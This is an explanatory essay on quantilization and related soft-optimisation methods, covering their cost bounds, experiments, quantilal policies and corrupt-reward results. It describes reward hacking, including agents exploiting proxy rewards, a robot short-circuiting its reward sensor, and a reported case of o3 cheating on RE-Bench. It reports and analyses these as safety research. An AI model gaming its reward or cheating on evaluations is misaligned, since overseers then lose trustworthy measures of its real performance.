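Misestimating k by a factor of ten in either direction loses only about 10 points. With larger errors, overestimating k leads at worst to imitating D, while the loss from underestimating it has no limit, so it is sensible to guess high. A long record of ordinary behaviour can support the guess. If people have done a job 3,000 times without a certain kind of accident, the rate is probably below one in 1,000, and an accident with a cost of 1,000 then adds at most 1 to k. For an accident with a cost of a million, the same bound requires 3 million trials without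 one. No such record exists for harms that would be both enormous and unprecedented, so k is then a matter of judgement.

Another objection is that a quantilizer is just a maximiser limited to short outputs, and few people would trust a powerful maximiser merely because its output was short. The best of 1,024 draws from D is typically near the top thousandth, and ten bits are enough to identify it. So a maximiser that may output only ten bits, which a simple program reads as the number of a draw, does about as well as a quantilizer with q = 0.001. The reverse also holds if D consists of random computer programs, in which any given ten-bit program turns up about once in a thousand draws. If that program is the best of its length, a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q picks it or something that scores at least as high.

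The objection is a good reason not to use random programs or random motor commands as D. It doesn't apply when D is human behaviour, because a plan can be short to describe and still be something people almost never do. With ten bits, the quantilizer then only selects among about a thousand things that a person might have done anyway.

Useful plans may also be too rare in D. If only one human attempt in a billion would solve a problem, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to solve it reliably, and the guarantee is then useless unless k is tiny. Taylor proposes the method for limited optimisation, and it suits tasks that people already do well some of the time. Improving D is often better than shrinking q for these tasks. If average workers succeed once in 1,000 attempts and experts once in ten, a quantilizer based on the experts can use q = 0.1 instead of 0.001, which lowers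 the cost multiplier from 1,000 to 10. The designer has to check that k isn't higher for the experts.

Taylor also proposed a variant called targeted-impact quantilization. As MIRI describes it, the designer specifies a domain in which the quantilizer must have low impact and lets it have a large impact elsewhere. This could yield more benefit for the same cost, but only if the hidden costs arise inside the chosen domain. The designer would therefore need to know roughly where the proxy is wrong, and plain quantilization was attractive because it didn't require that knowledge.

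The last objection is that an agent that only has to do well enough might build a maximiser to do the work, since that is a very effective way to meet the goal. MIRI replies that building one isn't necessarily an effective way to quantilize. If people would build a maximiser in one case out of a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so in at most one case out of 100,000, however high the plan scores. The reply depends on delegation being rare in D, which is plausible for office workers but much less so for programmers, who write and run optimisers as part of their job. If 5 per cent of the plans in D hand the task to an optimiser and the proxy ranks those plans highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will delegate half the time.

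## Which reward errors quantilization tolerates

The k/q limit on expected hidden cost covers only the harm that the proxy misses. Ordinary behaviour can also be better than the proxy shows. For example, delivery drivers let pedestrians cross even though they earn nothing for it, and a quantilizer that selects for fast deliveries may let them cross less often. Carey works out what a designer can guarantee when the proxy may be wrong in both directions. Quantilization gives the best guarantee in only one of his three cases.

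### What the demonstrations have to show

Carey splits the intended value of an option x into two parts:

V(x) = U(x) + I(x)

Intended value is the proxy return U plus an implicit part I that the designer never wrote down. I is negative where the proxy overstates an option's value and positive where it understates it. A "robust reward problem" consists of a set of options, U, a range of possible functions I, and a base distribution D that comes from human demonstrations. The aim is to find the strategy with the highest expected intended value under the worst I in the range.

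If the function I were unrestricted, no strategy would have a guarantee, because some I would make whatever the strategy picked a bad choice. Carey therefore considers only cases where the demonstrations are "k-adequate", meaning that I averages at least −k under D. This condition reflects the idea that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but must then show it in the demonstrations. A driving instructor who never mentions pedestrians can still teach well if she brakes for them. If she also speeds through crossings, the learner cannot find out that this is wrong.

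Bounding this k is a weaker requirement than bounding the average hidden cost in the earlier guarantee, because benefits can offset harms. Suppose half of all ordinary plans hide a cost of 100 and the other half hide a benefit of 98. The average hidden cost is 50, counting benefits as zero, but I averages −1, so the demonstrations are k-adequate with k = 1. The guarantee then depends on how large I can be for a single option.

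| Limit on I | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| At most c | Quantilize | E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| At least −L | Maximise U or imitate D | The larger of max U − L and E_D[U] − k |
| None | Imitate D | E_D[U] − k |

### When the proxy understates value by at most c

In the first case, the proxy can overstate an option's value by any amount but understate it by at most c. The proof again uses the fact that a quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as D to pick any given option.

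1. Treat c − I(x), the amount by which I falls short of its maximum, as a cost. It is never negative, and its average under D is at most k + c.
2. The quantilizer multiplies this average by at most 1/q, so E_Q[c − I] ≤ (k + c)/q.
3. Rearranging gives E_Q[I] ≥ c − (k + c)/q = −k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

When c = 0, the formula reduces to the earlier bound. Otherwise, it adds a second term for the benefits of ordinary behaviour that selection may remove. At q = 0.1, the formula multiplies k by 10 and c by 9.

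The best q therefore rises with c. Take the earlier example of a thousand equally likely plans with proxy returns spread evenly from 0 to 100, and let k = 1.

| Largest understatement c | Best q | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 85.9 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 81.0 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 63.1 |
| 49 or more | 1 | 49.0 |

In the worst case for c = 10, one plan in the thousand is worth 10,990 less than its score, and every other plan is worth 10 more. A designer who compared the average outcome of ordinary behaviour with its average score would find a shortfall of only 1. If that designer assumed c = 0 and set q to 0.14, the guaranteed value would be about 25 instead of 63.

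No other strategy has a better guarantee in this case. The proof is the same as for hidden costs alone, except that *I* = *c* instead of *I* = 0 for every option without the loss.

### When the proxy overstates value by at most L

Suppose the proxy can overstate value by at most L but can understate it by any amount. This might be true of a film recommender, if the worst it can do is waste someone's evening. Picking the option with the highest proxy return then guarantees a value of at least max U − L, and imitating D guarantees an expected value of at least E_D[U] − k. No quantilizer between these two extremes has a higher guarantee than the better of them.

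To see why, take any strategy S and find the option x₀ that S picks least often relative to D. If the ratio there is λ, then S amounts to imitating D with probability λ and otherwise following some other strategy S′ that never picks x₀. Let I be −L for every option except x₀, and make x₀ good enough to bring the average under D up to −k. (This is possible whenever k is at most L. If k is larger, k-adequacy adds nothing to the limit L and the designer should simply maximise.) The expected intended value of S is then

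λ × (E_D[U] − k) + (1 − λ) × (E_S′[U] − L)

which is a weighted average of the imitation guarantee and something no larger than the maximiser's guarantee. Carey words his theorem as if no strategy could beat either guarantee. That can't be right when the two differ, but his proof supports the weaker claim.

In the example with a thousand plans, let L = 20. Maximising guarantees 80 and imitating guarantees 49. A quantilizer with q = 0.14 has an average proxy return of 93 but guarantees 73, because the proxy might overrate every plan the quantilizer keeps by 20. I would still average −1 under D if the discarded plans were about 2 better than they look. Quantilizing here lowers the proxy return by 7 points without adding any protection.

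A designer who knows both limits can use whichever bound is tighter for a given q. With k = 1, c = 1 and q = 0.2, a quantilizer's expected loss is at most 9. Quantilizing is therefore attractive if the proxy could overstate value by 1,000, but pointless if it could overstate it by only 5.

### When errors have no limit in either direction

Imitation still guarantees E_D[U] − k, since that follows from k-adequacy. Every other strategy can lose without limit. A strategy that differs from D must pick some option more often than D does and another less often. If the first has a hidden loss and the second a hidden gain that cancel in expectation under D, the strategy has a net expected loss, which can be made arbitrarily large by scaling both up.

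Suppose two plans are equally common in D, and a system picks one of them 51 per cent of the time. If that plan has a hidden harm of 1 million and the other has a hidden benefit of 1 million, then on average ordinary behaviour breaks even, while the system loses 20,000. The loss grows in proportion to the hidden amounts, so a quantilizer with q = 0.999 has no stronger guarantee than one with q = 0.01.

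Taken literally, the theorem also rules out any imitator a designer could build, because a trained network never matches D exactly. It is better read as a statement about worst cases. A slight departure from D does serious damage only if the hidden errors in the reward are enormous and happen to fall on actions that the system makes more likely than D does. Someone who finds that implausible for a given task has some idea of how large the errors can be, so they are no longer in the third case.

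### Adding a reward for imitation

A natural alternative to quantilization is to add an imitation term to the reward and maximise the total, for example

U(x) + λ log D(x)

where λ now sets the weight on imitation. Carey says that the published methods he knew for combining optimisation with imitation were all variations on a weighted sum of this kind. But the sum usually has a single highest-scoring option, and an agent that maximises it picks that option every time.

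With a thousand equally likely plans, log D(x) is the same for all of them, so the imitation term has no effect at any weight and the agent picks the plan with the highest proxy return. If the hidden loss averages k across the plans and all of it falls on that plan, the agent loses 1,000k, compared with about 7k for a quantilizer with q = 0.14. When the choice is continuous, the loss is unbounded for any method that settles on a single value. A quantilizer limits the loss by choosing at random. This objection doesn't apply to penalties on how far the agent's whole distribution moves from D, because those can leave the best policy random.

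### How realistic the favourable case is

Carey discusses which of the three cases resembles real tasks in a forum post, *When to use quantilization* (2019). He dismisses a limit on overstatement as unrealistic in general, because actions can do astronomical harm. For a fully general, autonomous task, he thinks errors without limit in both directions are the apt model, since the effects of even a demonstrated action could spread very far. Quantilization might still suit narrower tasks, under four conditions:

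1. It is enough to do better than a human demonstrator by a small factor, 1/q.
2. Everything important is either in the reward or in the demonstrations.
3. The system does not make enormous, unseen benefits rarer.
4. The proxy return rises steeply enough to make departing from imitation worthwhile.

The fourth condition is the easiest to check. Comparing the guarantees for quantilizing and imitating shows that quantilizing is better when

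E_Q[U] − E_D[U] > (k + c)(1 − q)/q

At q = 0.5, the top half of ordinary behaviour must beat the average by more than k + c, and at q = 0.1, the top tenth must beat it by more than 9(k + c). This threshold grows without limit as q shrinks, while the gain in proxy return usually flattens out. Quantilization is therefore most useful when some options are both fairly common and much better than average.

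The second condition may not hold, because demonstrators may exploit the proxy themselves. An example in the comments on *When to use quantilization* is a school that measures teachers by their pupils' test scores. The school could hire at random from all teachers above some threshold, which works if only a limited amount of the measured performance is fake. If every teacher already teaches to the test as far as possible, k has no obvious limit. The same problem applies when the base distribution comes from an AI model. If D consisted of o3's runs on RE-Bench, where it cheated about 30 per cent of the time, and the cheating runs scored highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.3 would cheat every time.

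The third condition is mainly about benefits that nobody has recognised. Losing a known benefit is a smaller problem, because the designer can notice that it has become rarer and add it to the reward. Suppose a laboratory rewards its researchers for finished reports, but its most valuable results come from occasional aimless tinkering. A quantilizer that ranks plans by the number of reports will drop the tinkering. This can happen even when the second condition holds, because the demonstrations included the tinkering.

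The designer now has to estimate c as well as k, and *Embedded Agency* warns that optimising harder can seem to improve a quantilizer's performance until it fails, which may happen suddenly. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) suggests basing the amount of optimisation on what the agent knows about its utility function, so that it optimises less in unfamiliar situations. This replaces a guess at the hidden cost with statistical evidence, but that evidence only covers behaviour similar to what the agent has already seen.

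Some evidence suggests that overstatement is less extreme than quantilization allows for. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) measured the tails of reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, where very large errors are rare. This weakens the case for guarding against errors of any size in these systems. The finding doesn't establish a limit L, though, and a reward model's scores don't measure the harm an overrated answer could do once somebody acts on it.

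The first condition is the earlier point that quantilization is no help with tasks that people almost never manage.

### Experiments on three simulated tasks

Carey tested quantilization on modified versions of three standard reinforcement learning tasks: Mountain Car, in which a car has to drive out of a valley; Hopper, in which a simulated robot has to hop forwards; and the Atari game Video Pinball.

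| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What the reward maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right, at every step | −1 per step | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | 1 per step, plus distance moved | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for time the ball spends between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

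The Mountain Car proxy has the same flaw as the points in the boat race. It rewards a good position at every step, so the car can earn more by staying near the finish than by crossing it. In Hopper, however, forward lean was associated with better performance in the human demonstrations. Carey played all the Mountain Car demonstrations himself, and he and a student volunteer played the Hopper ones. His breakdown of the Hopper data, 1,462 and 2,273, adds up to 3,735, so one of the figures is wrong. The pinball games came from an existing dataset of human play.

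He trained the quantilizers by behavioural cloning, in which a neural network learns to imitate demonstrations. Each quantilizer imitated only the top fraction q of the demonstrations. He reports results for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each. He compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy.

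The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximiser in all three tasks. This is weaker support for quantilization than it sounds, because Carey picked proxies that a maximiser would exploit, and in pinball he could also choose the size of the penalty. Plain imitation is a harder baseline to beat, because a network that ignores the proxy can't exploit it. Quantilization has to beat imitation to justify using the proxy at all.

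Quantilization clearly outperformed imitation only in Hopper at q = 0.01. Quantilizers with larger q were not much better than imitation in Hopper, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. According to the paper's abstract, however, quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks.

These results don't follow the theory's three cases. The guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, where the true reward is never higher than the game score, which makes c zero. In the other two tasks, the errors have no limit in either direction and a quantilizer has no guarantee, yet the one clear success was in Hopper. This is consistent with the theory, because the guarantee only limits how bad a quantilizer can be and doesn't ensure that it will beat imitation. Hopper went well because the demonstrations with the most forward lean were also better by the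 true reward, so the network had better examples to copy.

The theory doesn't cover errors from a limited sample or imperfect cloning. A small sample makes the outcome more variable, but it doesn't weaken the bound on the expected cost. Suppose a designer draws n options from D and picks one at random from the top m. The hidden costs of all n draws add up to nk on average, and the average over the top m is at most 1/m of that total. The expected cost is therefore at most nk/m, which is k/q again, however small n is.

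Cloning can break the bound, however, because a network may do things that no demonstrator would. If k = 1 and q = 0.1, the bound on expected cost is 10. A clone that acts outside D in 1 per cent of episodes, at a cost of 10,000 each time, adds 100 to the expected cost.

Small samples also make cloning harder. At q = 0.01, the network had about 38 demonstrations to learn from in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball, which is very few for learning pinball from the screen. The proxy return rose as q fell in Mountain Car and Hopper, as it should, but showed no clear trend in Video Pinball, so networks that copied higher-scoring games there did not reliably score higher. The poor result in Video Pinball probably reflects failed imitation more than a weakness in quantilization.

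The Hopper agent also departed from the theory by averaging over actions instead of choosing one at random. The demonstrators' keys could push each joint only with a force of −1, 0 or 1. The network predicted a probability for each force, and the agent applied the probability-weighted average, which might be 0.4. No demonstrator could have applied that force, so the agent has no cost guarantee. Carey's one clear success therefore came from an agent that imitated the best demonstrations but was not strictly a quantilizer.

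In an older experiment that did not use cloning, Everitt and colleagues put agents in a grid with one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, earned high observed reward but low true reward. A softmax version, which chooses more randomly, earned medium observed reward and only slightly more true reward than Q-learning. The quantilizing agent earned about as much observed reward as Q-learning and much more true reward, but with much more variance.

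Arithmetic explains this pattern. With four goals, an agent that settles at random on one of the five best-looking tiles averages 0.92 in observed reward and 0.72 in true reward. It still settles on the corrupt tile one time in five and gets no true reward. The result depends on good tiles outnumbering bad ones near the top of the ranking. With a single goal tile, the same agent would choose the corrupt tile half the time.

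### Later work

Direct tests of quantilization are still rare. A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, studied variants of it in 2023. Their *AISC team report: Soft optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* argues that an agent with correct beliefs about the proxy's errors should maximise expected value, and that limited optimisation makes sense only because such beliefs are hard to obtain. In one simulated example, the errors came from several sources with different averages. Expected intended value then rose and fell repeatedly as the proxy return increased, so avoiding only the highest scores would not have been enough. The team left experiments on limited optimisation for future work.

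Kolb's *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a proposal for the 2025 camp, describes such experiments for deep reinforcement learning and small language models. The agent would sample behaviour from D on the condition that its return exceeds a threshold, rather than using a fixed q. A practical version would smoothly cap the return, so that the agent gains almost nothing by exceeding the threshold. In the language model tests, a larger reward model could stand in for the true reward. The proposal contains no results.

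Researchers have studied quantilization less than best-of-n sampling and its variants, which are easier to run on language models. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, examines how strongly to apply such methods before the true reward starts to fall.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that quantilizers will lose too much performance to be a worthwhile safety measure, because they restrict an agent's planning everywhere, including where the proxy is right. The worked example supports this only in part. With k = 1 and c = 0, quantilizing at q = 0.14 lowers the average proxy return from 100 to 93, a modest loss. The loss is much larger when good behaviour is rare in D, and no published test has yet measured it on a task that people would pay an AI system to do.

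## Quantilization over many time steps

A quantilizer that chooses an entire plan at once makes one random draw, so a single limit of 1/q covers the whole plan. Reinforcement learning agents usually choose an action at each step. For these agents, a designer can either rank whole policies and draw one, or, at every step, rank the available actions and draw one.

### Quantilizing each decision

Suppose a lorry driver passes 20 rest stops on a trip and, under D, independently skips each one with probability 0.5. Skipping saves time, so a quantilizer with q = 0.5 that ranks actions by speed at each stop always skips. It skips any given stop only twice as often as a driver following D, but it skips all 20 on every trip, while that driver does so on about one trip in a million (2²⁰ is 1,048,576).

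Whether this is dangerous depends on how the hidden cost arises. If each skipped stop adds its own small risk, the expected cost at each stop at most doubles, and so does the total. Taylor studied this case as a series of independent games in which both proxy return and hidden cost add up. If the average hidden cost of game t under D is k_t, then

expected total cost ≤ k₁/q + k₂/q + … = (k₁ + k₂ + …)/q

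so the total grows by the same factor as for a single choice, however many games there are. But if the driver is in danger only after skipping all 20 stops, the expected cost grows about a millionfold.

Drawing from the top half of whole trips would keep the factor at 2 in both cases, but would lose most of the benefit. Suppose an agent makes 20 independent decisions, and the proxy return of each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under D. Picking from the top tenth at every decision gains about 1.75 per decision, or 35 in total. Picking from the top tenth of whole sequences gains only 7.8, because high and low returns largely cancel over 20 decisions. To gain 35 this way, the agent would need a q of less than one in a hundred trillion. This is probably why ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, as MIRI reports in its summary of Taylor's results.

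### When one decision leads to the next

The repeated-games result requires that no decision affects the situation the agent faces at the next one. That is rarely true in a Markov decision process, where actions change the state.

Suppose a can-collecting robot starts its shift outside a fenced yard, and a second gate leads from the yard to a storeroom. Under D, the robot goes through each gate it reaches with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays where it is for the rest of the shift. Ignoring walking time, it spends on average 90 per cent of its time outside, 9 per cent in the yard and 1 per cent in the storeroom.

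If the storeroom has the most cans, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 at each gate always goes through. Each choice is at most ten times as likely as under D, but the share of time spent in the storeroom rises from 0.01 to 1, a factor of 100. Any hidden harm in the storeroom grows by the same factor. With six such gates in a row, the factor would be a million.

The designer could correct for this by raising q at each gate to √0.1, or about 0.32. The robot would then reach the storeroom 10 per cent of the time, ten times as often as under D. But the right q depends on how many decisions lead to the same outcome. Over 20 gates, q would have to be about 0.89 at each one, and applying that value to independent decisions would lose most of the possible gain.

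How the agent ranks its actions also matters. A robot that ranks them by a long-range forecast may enter the yard only because the storeroom comes next. The designer could instead divide the task into short stretches and rank behaviour in each by how highly a person rates the situation at the end. The robot would then enter the yard only if people rated being there highly. A chess program built this way could play much better than the people it draws its moves from, since many small improvements add up over a game. But the approach relies heavily on people's judgement, and people misjudge many of the best chess positions.

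### Quantilal policies

*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) gives a method for limiting the share of time spent in each state, which is the quantity that matters here. The method applies to Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. The proxy return is a discounted sum of rewards that depend on the state, and the hidden cost is a discounted sum of unknown nonnegative penalties, one for each state. The designer knows only that the hidden cost averages at most η per discounted time step under a reference policy D. Here η corresponds to k in the single-choice case.

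Let μ_π(s) be the share of discounted time that policy π spends in state s, and μ_D(s) the share under D. As with a single choice, the hidden cost is highest when the whole penalty falls on the state where μ_π(s)/μ_D(s) is largest, and policy π then pays η times that ratio. Its guaranteed value per time step is therefore

(1 − γ) U(π) − η × (largest value of μ_π(s)/μ_D(s))

Kosoy calls a policy that maximises this expression quantilal. The expression has the same form as the guarantee for a single choice, E_Q[U] − k/q, with the largest ratio in place of 1/q. If a policy visits a state that D never visits, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

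Suppose the robot at the two gates earns a proxy reward of 0 for each step outside, 6 for each step in the yard and 10 for each step in the storeroom. Let η = 0.2.

| Policy | Share in yard | Share in storeroom | Average proxy reward | Largest ratio | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow D | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Always stop in the yard | 1 | 0 | 6 | 11.1 | 3.78 |
| Always enter the yard, then follow D | 0.9 | 0.1 | 6.4 | 10 | 4.4 |
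| Always go to the storeroom | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | −10 |

The third policy is the quantilal one. It chooses at random at the second gate, and every deterministic policy has a lower guarantee. Always stopping in the yard would let a penalty there do more harm, while spending a tenth of the time in the storeroom brings the ratio in both places to exactly 10. In ordinary optimisation, by contrast, some deterministic policy is always among the best.

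The quantilal policy is the designer's equilibrium strategy in a game where the designer chooses a policy and an adversary chooses the penalties. In this example, the adversary's best choice is a hidden penalty of 1.6 per step in the yard and 5.6 in the storeroom, which averages 0.09 × 1.6 + 0.01 × 5.6 = 0.2 under D, as required. After these penalties, a step in either place is worth 4.4, so the robot can't do better by changing its policy. The adversary can't do better either, because the ratio is 10 in both places and moving penalties between them changes nothing. The adversary is used only to find the worst case, and real penalties will usually do less harm.

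Here the quantilal policy matches a quantilizer that draws from the top tenth of whole plans. In the 20 independent games, if the state records which option the agent has just chosen, the same rule makes the agent pick from the top options in each game separately. The designer doesn't have to decide in advance whether to quantilize steps or plans, because limiting the share of time in each state gives the appropriate version in both cases.

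A quantilal policy never needs to depend on how the agent reached a state or, with ordinary discounting, on the time. It can depend on where the agent starts, however, because the starting point affects how much time the agent would spend in each state under D. Following D guarantees D's average proxy reward minus η whatever the discount factor, so longer horizons don't make the guaranteed average arbitrarily bad.

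#### Finding the policy

Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, which makes the policy fairly easy to compute. The unknowns are the shares of time μ(s, a) and the guaranteed value G, and a linear program maximises G under four conditions:

1. The shares are not negative and add up to one.
2. They are consistent with the environment. For each state s′, the share of time there equals (1 − γ) times the probability of starting in s′, plus γ times the sum over all pairs (s, a) of μ(s, a) × P(next state is s′, given s and a).
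3. The share is zero in every state that D never visits.
4. For every state s that D does visit, G is at most the average proxy reward minus η μ(s)/μ_D(s), where μ(s) is the total share of time in s.

Each inequality in the fourth condition represents an adversary who puts the whole penalty on one state. Once the program has found the shares, the policy takes action a in state s with probability μ(s, a)/μ(s). Kosoy proves that this gives an exact quantilal policy in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a grid with 25 cells and five actions, the program has only 126 unknowns.

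Limiting optimisation in this way is therefore not fundamentally harder than maximising a reward in a known environment. But the program needs the transition probabilities and the share of time that D spends in every state. A language model or a robot with a camera has too many states to list, so deep reinforcement learning has to replace the exact limit with an approximate penalty.

#### What the guarantee assumes

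The guarantee holds only if the hidden cost is a sum of penalties for individual states. It fails for the lorry driver who is in danger only after skipping all 20 stops. If the state records the current stop and whether the driver has just skipped it, a policy that skips every stop has a largest ratio of 2. By the formula, the hidden cost can then at most double, but it actually grows a millionfold.

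Adding a count of skipped stops to the state solves this problem. Under D, the state "all 20 skipped" occurs about once in a million trips, so a policy with a ratio of at most 2 can reach it only about twice in a million. However, such a policy can skip only about 12 stops on average instead of 20. If the state recorded the entire history, the rule would become a quantilizer over whole trips, with no further assumption about the cost and the same loss of benefit. The designer has to decide which combinations of events might be dangerous and record only those, which again requires some idea of where the proxy could be wrong.

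### Corrupted rewards

Everitt and colleagues assume a limit on the number of states where the reward is wrong, and use no reference policy. In their corrupt-reward Markov decision process, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and changes nothing in most other rooms. In the boat race, it raises the observed reward on the loop through the lagoon. The model covers mistakes in the reward as well as faulty sensors, provided the error depends only on the state.

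#### No free lunch

Without any limit on the corruption, no agent can do well in every case. Everitt and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret of any agent is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image:

1. In the mirror world, each state's true reward is 1 minus its original value, and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same.
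2. The agent observes the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If its average true reward is G in the original world, it is 1 − G in the mirror world.
3. Let B and W be the best and worst averages that any agent could earn in the original world. The agent's regret there is B − G. In the mirror world, the best possible average is 1 − W, so its regret is G − W.
4. The two regrets add up to B − W, so at least one of them is half of B − W or more. Choosing the original world where B − W is largest gives the theorem.

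The house robot could avoid the shower and bake cakes instead, but the corrupt reward might equally be the one for cakes. The theorem isn't surprising, since it allows observed rewards that have no connection to the true ones, but it shows that any method for handling faulty rewards must assume something about the faults. Better learning or more experience of the same rewards can't remove that need.

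#### Why learning about the corruption can fail

Even if at most m states are corrupt, a Bayesian agent, which uses the observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones, can do almost as badly as possible. This can happen, for example, when m = 2 and there are 100 states where corruption is possible.

The proof constructs a world in which the agent's beliefs lead it astray. After visiting every state, the agent prefers some state s*, which may or may not be the one with the highest observed reward. Now take a world with exactly the same observed rewards, where s* has the lowest possible true reward, 0.01, and the state that looks worst has a true reward of 1. Only two states need to be corrupt for this to happen. The agent can't distinguish this world from the one it believes in, so it stays in s* and loses 0.99 at every step. An agent that simply maximises observed reward does just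 as badly. (If s* is itself the state with the lowest observed reward, no corruption is needed.)

These are worst-case results, and an agent whose beliefs happened to be right would do well. Everitt and colleagues obtained them in an otherwise very easy environment, where high rewards are common and the agent can move to any state in one step and stay there. Difficulty with exploration or planning therefore doesn't explain the failure.

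#### The bound for a quantilizing agent

Random choice helps because the adversary has to place the corruption without knowing which state the agent will settle in. The quantilizing agent in the paper visits all N states, draws one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Everitt and colleagues assume that at most a share δ of the states have a true reward below δ, for every δ between 0 and 1. At least half the states must then be worth 0.5 or more, for example. The bound follows in three steps:

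1. The agent can choose from about (1 − δ)N states or more, and at most m of them are corrupt. The chance of picking a corrupt one is therefore at most m/((1 − δ)N).
2. A state that isn't corrupt gives a true reward of at least δ, so the average true reward is at least δ × [1 − m/((1 − δ)N)].
3. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/N), which limits the regret per step to 1 − (1 − √(m/N))².

| Share of corrupt states, m/N | Best threshold δ | Limit on regret per step |
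|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

With 1,000 states and one of them corrupt, the agent draws from about 32 states and picks the corrupt one at most 3 per cent of the time. It can lose up to another 3 per cent of the maximum reward because it accepts states with rewards as low as 0.97.

The result is close to the earlier k/q guarantee. If D makes every state equally likely, the average hidden cost k is at most m/N, because a corrupt state can hide a cost of at most 1, and the agent keeps a fraction q of about 1 − δ. A uniform D was a poor choice for a robot that had to get 20 commands right in a row, but it is reasonable here because good states are assumed to be common.

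Randomising is useful because an optimiser seeks out states where errors inflate the reward. If corrupt states were scattered at random, randomising would achieve nothing, because the agent would rarely end up in one anyway.

The agent must also randomise over states rather than actions. Suppose 99 actions lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one action leads to a sound state with a reward of 0.99. Two standard methods, softmax and ε-greedy, randomise the choice of action, so an agent using either spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state, however much randomness the designer adds. The quantilizing agent picks randomly between the two states, so it ends up in the sound one half the time.

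#### The gridworld results

In the grid experiments described earlier, Q-learning with one goal tile averaged an observed reward of 0.923 but a true reward of only 0.0085. The table gives average true rewards over 100 runs of a million steps each. Its last column shows the result of choosing with equal probability among the corrupt tile and the goal tiles, the only tiles above the threshold (empty tiles were worth 0.1).

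| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizing agent did about as well as it would by choosing evenly between the tiles that pass the threshold. With one goal tile, it did much worse at the two higher thresholds. The same two tiles pass all three thresholds, so the threshold should have made no difference. The gap between 0.45 and 0.049 is far too large to be chance over 100 runs, so the agent apparently didn't choose evenly between the tiles. Its worst result was still better than Q-learning's, but barely better than softmax's.

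The theoretical bound doesn't apply to these grids, because good tiles are too rare. At δ = 0.8, the bound requires at least five of the 25 tiles to be worth 0.8 or more.

### Why sampling high-return policies fails

In most tasks, the agent can't find one good state and stay there, so a natural extension of quantilization is to rank policies by observed return and draw one from the top. This can fail completely even when only one state is corrupt. If there are thousands of ways to reach and leave that state, thousands of policies collect its inflated reward. These policies may fill the entire top of the ranking, in which case any draw selects one of them.

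The k/q guarantee still holds here, but it no longer provides much assurance. If D makes all policies equally likely and many of them pass through the corrupt state, the average hidden cost k is large even when few states are corrupt. A quantilizer over policies is therefore safer when D comes from people who seldom visit the corrupt state.

Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the policies to get their reward from different states. Their general agent first finds non-overlapping groups of states, each providing enough observed reward to some policy. It then draws a state at random from all the groups combined and follows the policy for that state's group. A policy that gets its reward from many states is more likely to be picked and less exposed to any single error.

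Suppose a policy loops evenly through four states, two of which have an observed reward of 1. Its average observed reward is 0.5, and if one of those two rewards is corrupt, its average true reward is still at least 0.25. Now suppose the agent chooses uniformly at random among ten such loops that share no states, with 20 rewarding states in total. If one of these is corrupt, the agent's average true reward is at least 0.5 × (1 − 1/20) = 0.475.

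The regret bound is then 1 − 0.475 = 0.525. This looks poor partly because the bound compares the agent with one that earns 1 at every step, which no agent can do if it has to travel between rewarding states. The bound becomes less informative as a task involves more travelling.

The general agent is also impractical, because it has to estimate the value of every policy that depends only on the current state. In a grid with 25 cells and five actions, there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ such policies, even counting only deterministic ones. Everitt and colleagues present the agent for theoretical purposes only. Kosoy's linear program needs far less computation for a grid of this size, but it requires a known environment and a reference policy.

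Everitt and colleagues speculate that in the boat race, a quantilizing agent would need to give up only about 20 per cent of its observed reward to choose among many winning policies, since circling scored about that much more than finishing. This is plausible if the agent counts all the ways of circling the lagoon as one option, but if it counts them separately, small variations on the circle could easily outnumber the winning policies.

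### Feedback about other states

The corrupt-reward problem is hard partly because an ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. The robot's only evidence about the shower's reward comes from a sensor that the shower has broken, so it gets no evidence that the reward is false. Everitt and colleagues use the term "decoupled feedback" for the alternative, in which the agent can learn in one state about the reward of another. For example, the robot could stand in the kitchen and ask a person whether showering is a good use of its time.

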